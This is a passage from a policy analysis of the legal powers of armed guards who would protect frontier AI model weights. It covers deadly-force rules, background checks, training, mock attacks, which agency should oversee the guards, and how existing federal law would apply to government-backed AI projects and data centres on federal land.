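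DOE's wording causes a problem when the copy has already been sent. The clause on escaping suspects applies to someone who *has committed* one of the listed offences. That makes sense for plutonium, because a fleeing thief usually still has it. If Congress added the theft of weights to the list without changing this clause, a guard might claim the right to shoot an engineer running to her car after her upload had finished, even though killing her would not bring the file back. If the upload were still running, someone in the control room could cut the connection instead.

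An armed team is an easier case while it is attacking, because guards don't have to wait for the first shot. The rules differ once the raiders flee with the drives. DOE's nuclear rule lets guards shoot raiders who are using weapons to escape, and *Garner* also allows deadly force against a fleeing suspect who has threatened an officer with a weapon. Under the oil reserve's rule, a guard would need to believe that the raiders still posed an imminent threat to him or someone else on the site, so he could not shoot them if they were running away without pointing their guns at anyone. An AI statute should let guards use deadly force against armed raiders who are still dangerous, even if the danger is now to people outside the site.

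Under a rule that allows deadly force only to protect life, guards could not use it to stop the theft of a model that could help build biological weapons, because stealing the model does not put anyone in *imminent* danger. The rule is hardest to defend in this case.

### Should some weights count like plutonium?

The argument for letting guards use deadly force to stop a theft of weights starts from DOE's existing practice with plutonium. DOE lets a guard shoot a thief who is taking half a kilogram, even though the thief would need more material, a design, skilled people and time to destroy a city, and the police would have a chance to catch him at every stage. It does so because the possible harm is enormous and the material may be impossible to find once stolen. If a model could give a small group the expertise to start an epidemic, the same reasoning applies. It is stronger in one respect,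 because a thief can give copies of the weights to any number of groups, while a stolen supply of plutonium is limited.

A foreign intelligence service could also exploit a life-only rule by sending unarmed thieves, whom the guards could not shoot unless the thieves threatened someone's life. At a site with excellent cyber defences, this could become the easiest way to steal the weights.

The first argument against using deadly force to stop a theft is that model weights are easy to copy. Shooting a thief who is carrying the weights is useless if he has already sent a copy abroad, and the company may need weeks to find out whether he has.

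The harm from stolen weights is also less certain than the harm from stolen plutonium. Plutonium's usefulness in a bomb is a matter of physics, but a model's usefulness to a terrorist depends on what he can already find elsewhere and whether he can get the materials and do the laboratory work. The delay between theft and harm does not by itself settle whether guards should be allowed to use deadly force, since stolen plutonium also takes time to be made into a bomb.

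Whether shooting the man would save lives overall depends largely on guesswork, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the bag holds a usable copy and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that stopping him keeps the model out of dangerous hands. Suppose also that a stolen copy adds a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Shooting him would then kill him but save 2.5 other lives on average. If the added chance is one in a million, the average falls to 0.025. Nobody, including the guard, can currently measure that chance well enough to tell these two cases apart.

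A site can also stop an unarmed thief in ways that would not work against armed raiders. It can have two sets of doors that never open together, a gate that holds vehicles, and enough guards to overpower him. If he fights hard enough to endanger someone, the guards may defend themselves. Sending an unarmed thief therefore works mainly against a badly designed building. Congress should require these measures before it considers letting guards shoot unarmed thieves.

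DOE's treatment of secrets supports the same conclusion. The government presumably considers some warhead designs at least as dangerous as any current AI model, yet DOE's rule does not let guards kill an unarmed person just to stop them from stealing such a design. Anyone who wants a more permissive rule for weights has to explain why weights need more protection than those designs. The best argument is that a model may help an unskilled thief, while a design is useful only to people who can already understand it. That argument could become convincing if tests showed that unskilled people with a particular model could do most of the work themselves.

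### Two possible wordings

The first wording follows the oil reserve's rule, with an addition for armed raiders:

> A guard may use deadly force only if he reasonably believes it is necessary to protect himself or another person from an imminent danger of death or serious bodily harm, or to stop the escape of a person who has used or threatened deadly force and who still poses a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm to others. He must reasonably believe no lesser means would be enough, and must give a warning if feasible. The theft, copying or destruction of model weights is not by itself such a danger or threat.

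The last sentence is meant to stop companies from training their guards to treat every theft of weights as an attack on human life.

The second would keep that text, except for its last sentence, and add a narrow exception:

> A guard may also use deadly force if he reasonably believes that it is the only way to stop a person from physically removing a usable copy of listed weights from the protected area. Weights are listed only if the agency has found, on published evidence and with the Attorney General's agreement, that their theft would pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm. This paragraph does not apply if the guard knows that the copy is encrypted and the key is secure, or that a copy has already left the site. An alarm alone does not justify the guard's belief.

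The agency would have to review each listing regularly, because a model is no longer especially dangerous once anyone can download an equally capable one. It should also refuse to list weights at a site that lacks the doors and encryption that make shooting unnecessary. With those conditions, the exception would cover very few sites and would rarely apply to an actual theft.

That rarity is a reason to prefer the first wording. The second would add little protection at a well-built site, and every guard there would have to learn an exception that is easy to misapply to a technician at night. It would also be more likely to fail in court under *Garner*. Congress could start with the first wording and ask the agency to report any model it finds whose theft would endanger lives as directly as the theft of plutonium.

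## Who should train, vet and oversee the guards?

An armed guard with arrest powers can do great harm if he is dishonest or badly trained, and his employer may have reasons to overlook these problems. A federal statute therefore needs someone outside the company to set standards and check that guards meet them. The NRC does this for private guards at reactors and fuel plants, and DOE does it for contractors' guards at its own sites.

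### Background checks

Under section 161A, the Attorney General must run a background check on every guard who uses the section's weapons, and section 73.17 of the NRC's rules sets out the steps. The guard fills in a form and gives his fingerprints. The FBI searches its criminal records and the database that gun dealers use, and answers "proceed", "delayed" or "denied". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company with preemption may not assign a guard to duties that involve these weapons until he has passed. The NRC's guide says the company should teach guards what would disqualify them, and that a guard may appeal a failed check. He needs a new check at least every five years, and another after a break in service.

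Very few companies use the scheme. PolicyRisk's *NRC Refreshes Gun Checks for Nuclear Site Security Guards* (2026) summarises a March notice in which the NRC expected six respondents to submit about 360 responses a year, taking 840 hours in total, or 2 hours 20 minutes per response. The country has more than 50 nuclear power plants, so most do not use the scheme, partly because many states already allow the weapons their guards carry. If every response were a routine five-year check, 360 a year would cover 1,800 guards, but new recruits need checks too, so the true number is probably lower. The paperwork is light enough for an AI company to manage, but an agency that copied the scheme would be adopting procedures that few companies have tried.

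The gun check shows only whether the law bars someone from having a gun, so it would not reveal a guard recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Companies that run nuclear reactors address that risk through a separate programme for everyone allowed into the protected area without an escort. They check each person's identity, criminal record and credit history, arrange a psychological assessment, and have supervisors watch for changes in behaviour.

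AI sites need this second programme more than the first, because their guards have keys to rooms that hold something easy to copy and sell. The NRC wants to stop requiring repeat credit checks because it has found that they add little. But it learned this from reactors, where a guard in debt has little to steal, so an AI rule should probably keep the checks. The NRC would also let companies do fewer repeat record checks if they join an FBI service that automatically reports new arrests. This is a good idea for AI sites, because with checks only every five years, a guard arrested a month after passing one could keep his rifle for almost five more years if nobody told the company.

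Vetting can also become an inquiry into a guard's opinions. The NRC states in its criteria for security staff that they do not authorise a company to investigate anyone's "reading habits, political or religious beliefs". An AI company might object to such a limit because RAND expects some insiders to steal out of conviction. The company could still act on what a guard does, such as copying a key or entering a hall where he has no work.

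### Shooting, fitness and training

Reactor guards must pass a daylight firearms course, a night course and a tactical course that imitates conditions at their site each year. On the day and night courses, they need 70 percent of the possible points with a handgun or shotgun and 80 percent with a semi-automatic rifle. They also need 80 percent on the tactical course. Part 1046 of DOE's regulations requires the department's armed guards to qualify twice a year, as often as California requires for its ordinary guard permit.

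DOE also requires guards who respond to attacks to run half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds and sprint 40 yards, starting face down, in 8.5 seconds. Members of the team that would storm a building to recover stolen material must run a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds and do the sprint in 8 seconds. The NRC's rule for fuel plants with weapons material uses the same times. At reactors, each company writes its own fitness test and the NRC approves it.

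For AI sites, the DOE sprint is a more useful test than a long run, because guards would cover short distances between a control room and a server hall in a building with locked doors. Both agencies also require medical examinations. Under the draft text for fuel plants in NRC (2026), for instance, an armed guard's sight must be correctable to 20/30 in the better eye, and the guard must be able to tell red, green and yellow apart.

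Shooting scores don't measure judgment, and guards at AI sites would arrest people far more often than they shot at them. Neither agency's firearms test would show whether a guard can stop an engineer who insists that her manager approved copying the weights. An AI standard should add exercises with actors, some playing thieves and some playing technicians who have forgotten their badges. A guard who draws his gun on a technician would fail. The NRC's text requires instruction on deadly force "as authorized by applicable State law". An AI statute with its own federal rule on deadly force would have to replace that phrase, or companies would teach guards the wrong law.

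### Mock attacks

The most demanding test is a force-on-force exercise, in which mock attackers try to reach a target while the guards try to stop them. Both sides use equipment that simulates gunfire. The attackers imitate the weapons and tactics in the NRC's official description of the threat. The company may not use more defenders than it commits to in the site's security plan, so it cannot add guards for the test. Afterwards the participants list what went wrong, and the company must fix it.

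Congress made these exercises mandatory in 2005. The NRC must evaluate each plant at least once every three years, deal with conflicts of interest among the people who run the exercises, and report to Congress every year. Companies hold their own exercises between the NRC's visits.

Even demanding tests can give misleading results. DOE's inspector general found in 2004 that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a 2003 exercise. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the same plant and reached the wall of its uranium store. Some cameras had not worked for months, and the guards had grown used to frequent false alarms. An agency that tests guards therefore has to keep the attack plan secret and also inspect the cameras and alarms between tests.

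At an AI site, the exercise should have two versions. In one, an armed team tries to take a marked drive off the site. In the other, an employee with a valid badge tries to take the drive or starts a large transfer from her desk. The guards pass if no usable copy leaves the site, which is a stricter test than catching the thief. Exercises in a shared building would have to happen at night, with the neighbours and police warned, because a passer-by could mistake them for a real attack.

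### Weapons counts, incident reports and inspections

The NRC requires a monthly count only of enhanced weapons, so a plant with only ordinary rifles under preemption does not have to do one. An AI statute limited to ordinary rifles would need its own counting rule. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a company check the numbered seal on a locked gun cabinet instead of each gun. The company must assign the count to two people, or to one person it monitors for signs of unreliability.

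The NRC allows up to 37 days between counts. Hanson (2020), in *Commissioner Hanson's comments on SECY-18-0058*, wanted to cut the limit to 33 days so that companies would complete every count. A company that always waited 37 days would make about ten counts a year instead of 12, and a 33-day limit would raise that to 11. Requiring a count every calendar month would solve the problem more simply.

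The NRC's 2023 rule gives companies 15 minutes, one hour, four hours or eight hours to report an incident, depending on its urgency. They have 15 minutes to report an attack. Companies must also report suspicious activity. Hanson warned that what counts as "suspicious" is subjective, but he would have left the decision to the companies. Leaving it to them is riskier at AI sites, where the activity might be a neighbour photographing a building she opposes. An AI rule should limit these reports to acts such as testing a door or using a false badge.

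Companies' reports are reliable only if the companies are honest, so inspectors have to look for themselves. In 2007 the NRC received a letter alleging that guards at the Peach Bottom reactor in Pennsylvania slept on duty. It referred the allegation to the plant's owner, which found no evidence. Later that year a guard's video of his sleeping colleagues reached a television station. The agency for AI sites should investigate such allegations itself, and the statute should protect guards who make them.

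### What the NRC proposes to loosen

Anyone who copies the NRC's current rules may end up with outdated ones, because the rule that the NRC proposed on 26 June 2026 would change many of the numbers for reactors.

| Requirement | Current rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders on site | At least ten | The company sets the number, or relies on police or other outside responders |
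| Tactical drills for each guard | Four a year | Two a year |
| Force-on-force exercise for each guard | Every year | Every three years |
| On-the-job training for responding to attacks | 40 hours | The company decides |
| Written exam | Required | Optional |
| Minimum age for an armed guard | 21 | Whatever gun laws allow |
| Shooting scores | 70 and 80 percent | The same |
| Review of the whole security programme | Every two years | The company sets the interval by risk |

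A company that relied entirely on outside responders would need the NRC's approval first, and its barriers would have to delay attackers until the responders arrived. Each site would still hold one full exercise a year, but the test the NRC runs every three years could count as that year's exercise. The proposal would also end the written follow-up reports that companies must send after the most and least urgent incidents, on the ground that the NRC's inspectors would cover them.

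The main reason the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives for the cuts in drills is that reactors have mature training programmes that have consistently worked. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the announcement that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". But the NRC asked the public whether the relief should extend to new reactors, which may have no such record. AI sites would be in the same position, so a drafter should start from the current numbers and relax them later if the guards do well.

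Staff turnover makes the difference larger than it looks. Suppose a quarter of a site's guards leave each year and the company spreads the exercises evenly. At any time, about one guard in eight would never have taken part in an exercise if they were held yearly, and about one in three if they were held every three years.

The NRC's final security rule is late. President Trump's May 2025 order on reforming the NRC gave it 18 months to finish its revisions, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which tracks the revisions, listed 23 November 2026 for the security rule, in line with that deadline. By May 2026, the group listed 11 January 2027 instead (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The NRC had finished its new rules on licensing hearings by 3 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*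 (2026), but there was no sign that month of a final security rule.

The NRC may also face less outside review. Under a rule published on 17 November, its independent committee of safety advisers would not review physical security or force-on-force tests, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

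### Which agency should be in charge?

The NRC has the closest experience, because it regulates armed guards who work for private companies on private land. But it knows little about AI and is losing staff, which leaves four departments as candidates. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the White House's budget for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff from the NRC. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people.

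| Department | Armed private guards it works with now | Knowledge of AI or secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Contractors' guards at nuclear weapons sites, under federal rules on arrest and force | Runs supercomputers and protects warhead designs | Little experience of regulating guards on companies' own property |
| Homeland Security | More than 10,000 contract guards at federal buildings | Advises companies on cyber and physical security | Its guards mostly screen visitors |
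| Justice | Contract guards at federal courts, whom the US Marshals Service deputises | The FBI investigates theft of trade secrets | It would also investigate and prosecute the guards |
| Commerce | No comparable force | Tests AI models and writes computer security standards | No experience with armed guards, and a very small AI staff |

The Department of Homeland Security seems the natural choice because it already works with private infrastructure of every kind, but its record with guards is mixed. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the department's contract guards had missed a banned item, such as a baton or a knife, in about half of 27 covert tests. Those guards were searching bags for weapons, which is similar to how guards at an AI site would search for storage drives.

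The Justice Department runs the background checks and knows arrest law best. But if it also trained and approved the guards, its prosecutors would have to judge shootings by people their own department had certified. The Commerce Department could decide which models are dangerous or valuable enough to protect, but it would have to build an armed-guard programme from nothing.

The Department of Energy is the best choice to set standards and run exercises. It has the rules, a national training centre and inspectors who test guards in mock attacks. The main objection is that the department is also a large user and promoter of AI. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving inspections and the power to withdraw approval to an office whose head does not answer to the department's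 AI programmes. The Department of Commerce would supply the list of covered models, so Energy would not have to judge the software.

Dividing responsibility between departments has a drawback, as with the NRC's firearms guidelines, which needed two approvals. Each company should apply to only one department. Commerce could update its list of covered models on a fixed schedule, and a model would stay covered until Commerce removed it.

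### What the Attorney General's approval adds

Under section 161A, the Attorney General approves the general guidelines but has no say over a company's application. The Attorney General can make sure the NRC's system fits federal gun law and the FBI can run the checks, but has less to decide than under section 161k, whose guidelines also cover arrests.

The Attorney General's approval of the guidelines would matter more in an AI statute, which would regulate arrests and deadly force as well as guns. Justice Department lawyers could compare the training with what the courts expect of police, and they neither employ the guards nor sell AI products. But the Attorney General serves the same President as the head of the department that wrote the guidelines. His approval would help prevent careless drafting, but would do much less to restrain an administration that wanted company guards to treat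 protesters harshly. The statute itself should therefore limit the crimes and places the arrest power covers, so that neither official can change those limits.

### Conditions on the powers

The agency needs a description of the threat to judge requests for rifles, and it could use the same description to decide how many guards are enough and whether a mock attack was fair. Companies could reasonably object that a private firm should not have to fight a foreign state. The NRC accepts this argument for reactors, and section 50.13 of its rules excuses owners from designing plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States. An AI rule could not copy the whole exemption, because foreign intelligence services are the most likely armed raiders. It could instead limit the size and equipment of the attacking force that companies must prepare for, for example to a few trained people with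 rifles and one insider, and leave defense against aircraft and armies to the government. The guards would then not need to know who had sent the attackers. The agency could publish the general description and keep the exact numbers secret, as the NRC does.

Companies would probably resist public reports of arrests and shootings, arguing that they teach attackers how guards respond. The statute could address this by putting guard positions and response times in a confidential annex. The company would call the agency and the FBI within an hour of an arrest or shooting. Within 30 days, the agency would publish the place, the suspected offence, the force used, any injuries and whether prosecutors brought charges. Civil-liberties groups could fairly object that the company would still write the first account of its own guard's conduct, so the FBI or the police should investigate every shooting,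 and the company should have to preserve its video. The agency could also use the published figures to spot unjustified arrests, for example if guards arrested 20 people in a year and prosecutors charged only two.

The power to withdraw approval is useful only if the agency can use it without leaving the weights unprotected. A company would object that an angry official could disarm a site overnight and expose the weights to theft. The agency should therefore be able to take smaller steps, such as taking one guard off armed duty, suspending the arrest power at one site, or withdrawing the rifles while the guards keep the weapons their state licences allow. The company would get a hearing within days. The Peach Bottom case supports the opposite worry, that the agency would never act against a company it works with every week. The NRC lets anyone petition it to take action against a licensee,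 and an AI statute could let anyone petition the agency in the same way and set a deadline for its written answer.

The companies should pay for oversight, since they choose to apply and they own what the guards protect. PolicyRisk notes that the NRC's fees from the industry cover nearly all its costs. The fee should depend on the number of armed posts, so that a start-up doesn't pay as much as a giant. Suppose the agency needs 20 people at $250,000 each to oversee ten sites, or $500,000 a site. A campus with ten posts needs about 50 guards, who would cost $6 million a year at $120,000 each, so the fee would add about 8 percent. Congress can send the fees to the Treasury and set the agency's budget separately, which would weaken the agency's incentive to please the companies that pay the fees.

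An expiry date would force Congress to review the record before renewing the powers. Companies would object that they could not plan a campus around guards who might lose their authority, and there is a recent precedent for their concern. In July 2023 Congress let Homeland Security's programme for security at high-risk chemical plants lapse, and the department lost the power to inspect more than 3,000 sites. Civil-liberties groups might instead fear that Congress would renew the powers routinely, without debate. The statute could set a term of, say, seven years, require an independent audit a year before the end, and give companies six months to wind down if Congress did nothing.

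The safeguards must not expire before the powers do. The NRC has recently given some of its rules conditional expiry dates, according to JD Supra's *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*. After significant objections, it withdrew the date proposed for its rule on assessing aircraft impacts. If a similar measure let the training and reporting rules for AI guards lapse, the guards would keep their rifles and arrest powers with nobody checking them. Congress could prevent this by making the powers end automatically whenever the rules on background checks, training or reporting are no longer in force.

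## Have proposals for government-backed AI projects dealt with armed guards?

A private company's guards need a new statute because federal powers mostly apply to federal property. Several people have proposed that the government fund, supervise or own frontier AI work, which could put the weights on federal land. Most of these proposals call for very tight physical security, but none of the main ones specifies who would carry the guns and under what law.

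### What the proposals ask for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He predicted that some form of the project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The essay "Lock Down the Labs" argues that data centres will need physical security on a par with the most secure military bases, including fortifications, extensive surveillance and an "onsite response team". Aschenbrenner wants the same security at sites that only run finished models for users. He expects China to consider using special operations teams, so the guards would presumably need at least rifles, but he does not discuss their weapons or powers.

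*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that AI companies, cloud providers and the government will form something like a joint venture, with a relationship to the Defense Department like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would probably have to take part, and the government would eventually provide the data centres' physical security. A defence contract does not by itself bring government security. Guards at a defence contractor's own factory are generally private guards under state law, so a Texas data centre on the Boeing model would still have trouble arming its guards with rifles unless the government sent its own guards.

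In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. It asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for top priority for AI supplies in defence orders, but neither request dealt with guards. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project, and military police guarded Los Alamos. A programme built on contracts with companies would need other guards.

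*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers physical security in the most depth. The two brothers, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator described an attack costing less than $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion site. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris did not disclose the method but wrote that a few hundred thousand dollars of protection would stop simple versions of the attack. One armed post would cost more, roughly $600,000 a year.

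Harris and Harris recommend new data centres far from cities, staffed by "cleared contractors". They would accept private background checks instead of official security clearances, which they consider too slow. At remote sites, the police would take longer to arrive, so armed guards would be more important, and there would be fewer bystanders, so armed guards would be safer to use. The chapters on physical security, staff and ownership contain no rules on the guards' weapons, arrests or use of force. Harris and Harris redacted many passages, so the full version could include such rules.

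Other proposals also leave open where guards would get their legal authority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct government control, perhaps created through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts. Making a company accept a contract does not give its guards any new powers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes fortress-like data centres modelled on the secure rooms where officials handle intelligence, with armed guards controlling who enters, but does not specify the source of the guards' authority.

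The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the White House to lead a two- to three-year effort to make RAND's top security level achievable. Facilities and security operations are two of the effort's five areas of work. IFP lists the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation as participants, "among others". It does not name the Justice Department, although the Attorney General has to approve the guidelines under both sections 161k and 161A.

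### What the government has ordered

President Biden came closest to putting private frontier AI on federal land. On 14 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14141, under which the Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites to lease for frontier data centres (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). The companies could own the buildings but had to bear the costs. The target for full operation was the end of 2027.

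The order treated the security of the weights as a condition of the lease. Applicants had to submit a plan for protecting the site, including rules on access. Companies would then have to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards chosen by the Commerce Department, and the order listed model weights among the things to protect. Its sections on sites and leases did not cover who the guards would be or what powers they would have. A lease could have required guards with rifles but could not have overridden a state law that denied them rifles.

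President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318. The new order also offers federal land for large AI data centres, but it does not require companies to follow security standards for model weights. It makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for keeping its own people and equipment safe, so a commander could use the clause to keep a risky tenant away from an ammunition store. The clause does not clearly require the tenant to protect a model. The new order has no similar clause for Department of Energy land.

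The day after Trump signed it, the Department of Energy named four sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the department is to combine its laboratories' computers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. The Genesis order's security requirements concern classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Section 161k can already cover guards at the laboratories, so the mission could start without giving them new powers.

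Companies are also bringing their models into the laboratories. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a formal push since 2025 for the laboratories to work with frontier AI companies, and argues that this matters for national security. OpenAI, for example, agreed in January 2025 to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

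Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and to apply them through its contracts. Those contracts could require guards, but the section does not give guards any powers. Latta's fiscal 2027 amendment on stolen weights concerned antitrust law and would not have given guards any powers either.

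On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump then named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Neither the accord nor the appointment could give a company's guards federal powers.

The table covers the proposals and orders with the most detail on sites and legal form. "Nothing" means that a document's parts on sites, security and legal form do not address the point.

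| Proposal or order | Facilities | Legal basis | Weapons | Arrest | Deadly force | Training and oversight of guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Data centres that train or run the models | Defence contracts or a joint venture, with a role for Congress | Nothing, beyond a "response team" | Nothing | Nothing | Security clearances only |
| U.S.-China commission's recommendation (2024) | None named | A programme funded by Congress | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
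| Harris and Harris (2025) | New, remote data centres | Public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Clearances or private background checks |
| Executive Order 14141 (January 2025, revoked) | Frontier data centres on Energy and Defense land | Leases | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | General physical security standards |
| Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) | Large AI data centres, some on federal land | Leases and other permissions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "Force protection" on military land |
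| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Department of Energy laboratories | The department's existing powers | Existing rules | Existing rules | Existing rules | Existing rules |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1513 | Systems that the Defense Department buys | Contracts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Security requirements still to be written |

These gaps can reasonably be defended. Aschenbrenner was predicting a project, not drafting a law, and he left its organisation as "a story for another day". Congress could add a clause on guards when it funded the project. But putting that clause into effect could take longer than setting up the project. The guidelines for section 161A took four years and the full rule took 17, while Biden's order allowed less than three years from signature to full operation. A project that left the guards until last could open with frontier weights on site and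 guards who had only the powers of private citizens.

### A private data centre on Department of Energy land

Suppose a company leases land at Oak Ridge, builds a data centre there and trains a frontier model. It owns the building, the machines and the weights, and it hires its own guards. Trump's 2025 order lists section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act among the laws under which the Department of Energy can offer land. The same section, in the U.S. Code, contains the power to arm guards, but meeting the conditions for offering land does not meet the separate conditions for arming guards.

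For the department to arm the company's guards under section 161k, three things would have to be true:

1. The guards work for a contractor or subcontractor of the department. A tenant pays the department rent and may do no work for it, so it is doubtful that the tenant is a contractor. Biden's order described the companies as parties to a "contract", which would have helped their case.
2. They protect "property under the jurisdiction of the United States". The land fits, but the servers and weights belong to the company. The company could point out that NASA's statute covers only property that the government owns, so "under the jurisdiction" must be wider. But if the phrase covered everything subject to American law, it would cover every building in the country. A court would probably limit it to property that the government controls.
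3. The property is at a facility "owned by or contracted to the United States". The government owns the land but has not bought or hired the data centre. A lawyer might call the whole Oak Ridge reservation the facility, which would solve this problem but not the one about property.

The company's guards would therefore probably fail the test. Even if the department armed them, they could not arrest someone for stealing the weights, because theft of a company's trade secrets is not among the crimes that section 161k covers.

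The Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy make rules against trespass on land under its control. If the department applied those rules to the leased site, a guard could use section 161k powers to arrest someone he saw climbing the fence, but not to arrest an engineer who walked out with the model, although the engineer is the greater danger.

The department could guard the building with its own employees. Section 161k lets it arm them when necessary for "the common defense and security", even if they are not protecting federal property. They would have to be on official duty, so the department would need a lawful reason and money from Congress to guard a private building. The limits on arrests also apply to them.

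Oak Ridge also has armed guards for the uranium at Y-12, who could help if the data centre were raided. Relying on them would create a new weakness, because attackers could raid one site to draw guards away from the other. The department would need enough guards to defend both at once.

The government could avoid this problem by owning the servers and hiring the company to run them. The guards would then be protecting federal property at a federal facility, and anyone who carried a drive out would be stealing from the government. Copying would be harder to prosecute as theft, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether copied information counts as stolen government property.

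A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips may not want to sell them. The government could buy only the drives that hold the weights and pay the company to look after them, which would cost very little. This might satisfy the wording of section 161k, but a judge could see it as merely a way to give a company's guards federal powers.

A model trained on secret nuclear weapons data would be a special case because the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to pass on such data in order to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Guards with section 161k powers could therefore arrest a spy for taking the model, regardless of who owned the machines.

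### Contract guards and military bases

Military bases have fences, armed police and space, but section 2465 of title 10 of the U.S. Code generally bars the Defense Department from spending its funds on contracts for security guards there. The exceptions include government-owned sites that companies operate, some overseas bases, and guard services that were already under contract in September 1983. After the September 11 attacks, Congress temporarily relaxed the ban, and the Army hired contract guards at dozens of bases.

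The ban concerns the department's own spending, so it would probably not cover a company that leased land on a base and paid its own guards. If the department paid the company to run the data centre and the price included guards, the ban might apply, unless the government owned the site and the exception for company-run sites covered it.

Working on a military base would not give the company's guards more power. They would still be private guards, and they would need the commander's permission to bring in weapons. State criminal law might apply to them directly or through a federal law that adopts state offences, depending on what authority the federal government took over when it acquired the land.

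The Defense Department's own personnel are in a much stronger position. Section 2672 of title 10 lets the Secretary of Defense authorise them to carry guns and make arrests while protecting property that the department controls. They can arrest for any federal felony on reasonable grounds, not only for crimes against government property. They could therefore arrest the engineer for theft of trade secrets if their duties covered the data centre. There is some doubt about that because the data centre would be privately owned, although the department would own the land under it.

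An older law, still in force as section 3108 of title 5, appears to forbid the government to hire guard companies at all. In 1892 the Carnegie steel company brought in armed Pinkerton agents during a strike at Homestead, Pennsylvania, and people on both sides died in the fighting. Congress responded in 1893 by barring the government from employing anyone who works for the Pinkerton Detective Agency "or similar organization".

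In *United States ex rel. Weinberger v. Equifax* (1977), a federal appeals court held that an organisation is "similar" to the Pinkerton Detective Agency under the Anti-Pinkerton Act only if it offers quasi-military armed forces for hire. Federal purchasing rules follow that reading and add that a company does not meet this test merely by supplying armed guards. The government could therefore hire an ordinary guard company for an AI site. A contractor that sold teams able to fight off foreign commandos would be more likely to fall under the ban, though contractors at nuclear weapons sites already employ assault teams to recover stolen material. Congress could remove any doubt with a one-sentence exemption.

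### Would a government-backed project need a new statute?

The answer depends on the site. The table assumes that an engineer tries to leave with a copy of the weights.

| Site | Who could have federal authority to carry guns now | Could they arrest the engineer under federal law? | New statute needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government computers at an Energy laboratory | The laboratory's guards | Yes if she takes a government drive, unclear if she only copies the file | A short amendment on copying would help |
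| A company's data centre on leased Energy land | Probably only Energy employees | Generally not | Yes |
| A company's data centre on a military base | Defense Department personnel | Probably | Not if the department provides the guards |
| A company's own site with an Energy contract | Guards protecting government property there | Only for crimes involving that property or nuclear secrets | Yes, for the company's weights |
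| A company's own site with no federal contract | No one on the company's staff | No | Yes |

A project that kept every copy of its weights on government machines could rely on existing law with a small amendment. Section 161k could cover it, and the department already has training, inspections and rules on force. The amendment would add the theft or copying of listed weights to the crimes for which the department's guards can make arrests. It would not have to override state gun laws for private companies or create a new regulator.

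Few of the proposals describe such a closed project. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed. Harris and Harris suggest paying investors from sales of models the project judges safe to sell. If the project trained a model at government sites and then licensed it to run in commercial data centres, thieves could target the commercial sites, whose guards would work under state law. The project would have to keep its most dangerous weights off those sites, encrypt them there, or ask Congress for the same statute that private developers need.

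A President who wanted to act quickly could try deputation instead. Justice Department rules allow the US Marshals Service to make special deputies of private court guards and other people whom a senior official designates. That could give selected guards at an AI site federal arrest powers within weeks. But it would also let one department grant and withdraw those powers without the public standards, limited list of crimes or independent inspections that a statute could require. Deputation might be defensible for a few months, for example after a raid on another site, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement for guards who work for a company.
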